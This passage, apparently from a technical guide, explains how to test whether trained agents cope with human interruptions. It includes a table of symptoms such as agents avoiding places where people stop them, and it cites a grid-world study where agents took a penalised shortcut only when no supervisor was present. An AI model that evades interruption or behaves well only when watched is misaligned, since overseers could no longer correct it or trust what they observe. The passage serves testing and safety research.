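Testing can also take fewer runs if it stops once the answer is clear. Checking an ordinary significance test after every run produces too many false alarms. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines a sequential test, which allows repeated checks, with scores that carry more information than pass or fail. Such scores need some care here, because one that gives a lander credit for staying upright would favour hovering.

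### Finding the cause

The four-way comparison can show that something has gone wrong, but the same symptom can have several causes.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Idling | The agent avoids places where people stop it, or it had too little practice there | Start it beyond the point where people used to step in. An agent that turns back is avoiding the place; one that tries and fails lacks practice. |
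| Detours | The agent avoids interruptions, or the direct route is worse for another reason | Send the agent trained without interruptions. If it takes the same detour, the task is the cause. If not, move the stop button and see whether the detour moves too. |
| Rushing | The agent expects somebody to cut it off, or the reward penalises every step | Train another agent with the same penalty and no cut-offs. If the first agent can see a clock, change only the clock. |
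| Failure only after handback | The memory is misleading, or the override left the agent in a bad position | Let the agent reach the same position under its own control. If it then succeeds, suspect the memory. |
| More interruptions than the comparison agent | Interruptions pay better than the task, or the agent is less skilled | Compare the training reward on interrupted and uninterrupted runs. |

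None of these tests is conclusive alone. For instance, an agent that turns back from the yard may be avoiding real puddles. Comparing it with the agent trained without interruptions helps here too, because that agent has met the same puddles but people have never carried it indoors.

### Late, mistaken and unfamiliar interruptions

Real interruptions rarely arrive exactly when they should, so the tester should try several timings. In RLIF, a lander trained with stops that came 20 steps late still succeeded 35% of the time, but with a delay of 32 steps it almost never succeeded. A tester who had tried only the 20-step delay would have concluded that the method was weakened but still usable.

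Mistaken interruptions are useful for studying handback. If someone takes over from a robot that is doing well and the robot fails after getting control back, the failure can't be blamed on a problem that was already developing. Justified interruptions are harder to interpret because they happen when the robot is already in trouble.

The tests should include at least one kind of interruption that was absent from training. Conrad and colleagues trained networks with four simulated supervisors and saved a fifth, which flew straight ahead, for testing. The fifth did less harm than a supervisor that deliberately steered towards traffic, even though the networks had trained with the latter. Unfamiliar interruptions aren't necessarily the hardest, so the tests should also include difficult examples of familiar ones. For language models, a developer could use the web tasks of Zou and colleagues,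 training an agent on added and revised requests and saving withdrawn requests for the test.

### What can mislead the tester

An agent may behave differently when it can tell that nobody is going to step in. To test this, Leike and colleagues built a grid world in which the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present half the time, and the agent can see whether it is there. Both of their agents learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. They could learn this from a visible signal that accompanied the penalty, without any understanding of tests.

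Switching interruptions off can create such a signal. If the person leaves the yard for the "off" tests, robot C may go out and collect boxes, and the tester will conclude that it never learned to avoid the yard. The person should therefore stay at the controls with the button disconnected, and the tester should also do a separate set of runs with nobody there. A large difference between the two means that the robot is responding to the person's presence. Similar scores suggest only that the robot isn't responding to the signals the tester varied. As Leike and colleagues point out, tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

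Simulated supervisors can mislead in the other direction, by making interruptions look easier to handle than they are. A program applies the same rule every time, while real people differ in patience, step in late and sometimes make things worse. The standard aircraft network lost 23% of missions when programs stepped in at scheduled times and 65% when a human operator chose the moment. Timing probably explains much of that gap, because the figure rose to 47% with a program that was more likely to step in as traffic came closer. The rest may reflect how people steer and hand back control, though only one operator took part.

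Hundreds of runs with real people are expensive, so a reasonable compromise is to record a few dozen, measure how late and how erratic the interruptions are, and make the simulated supervisor equally late and erratic. Several people should take part, and they shouldn't know which agent they are watching, because someone who expects an agent to fail is likely to interrupt it sooner.
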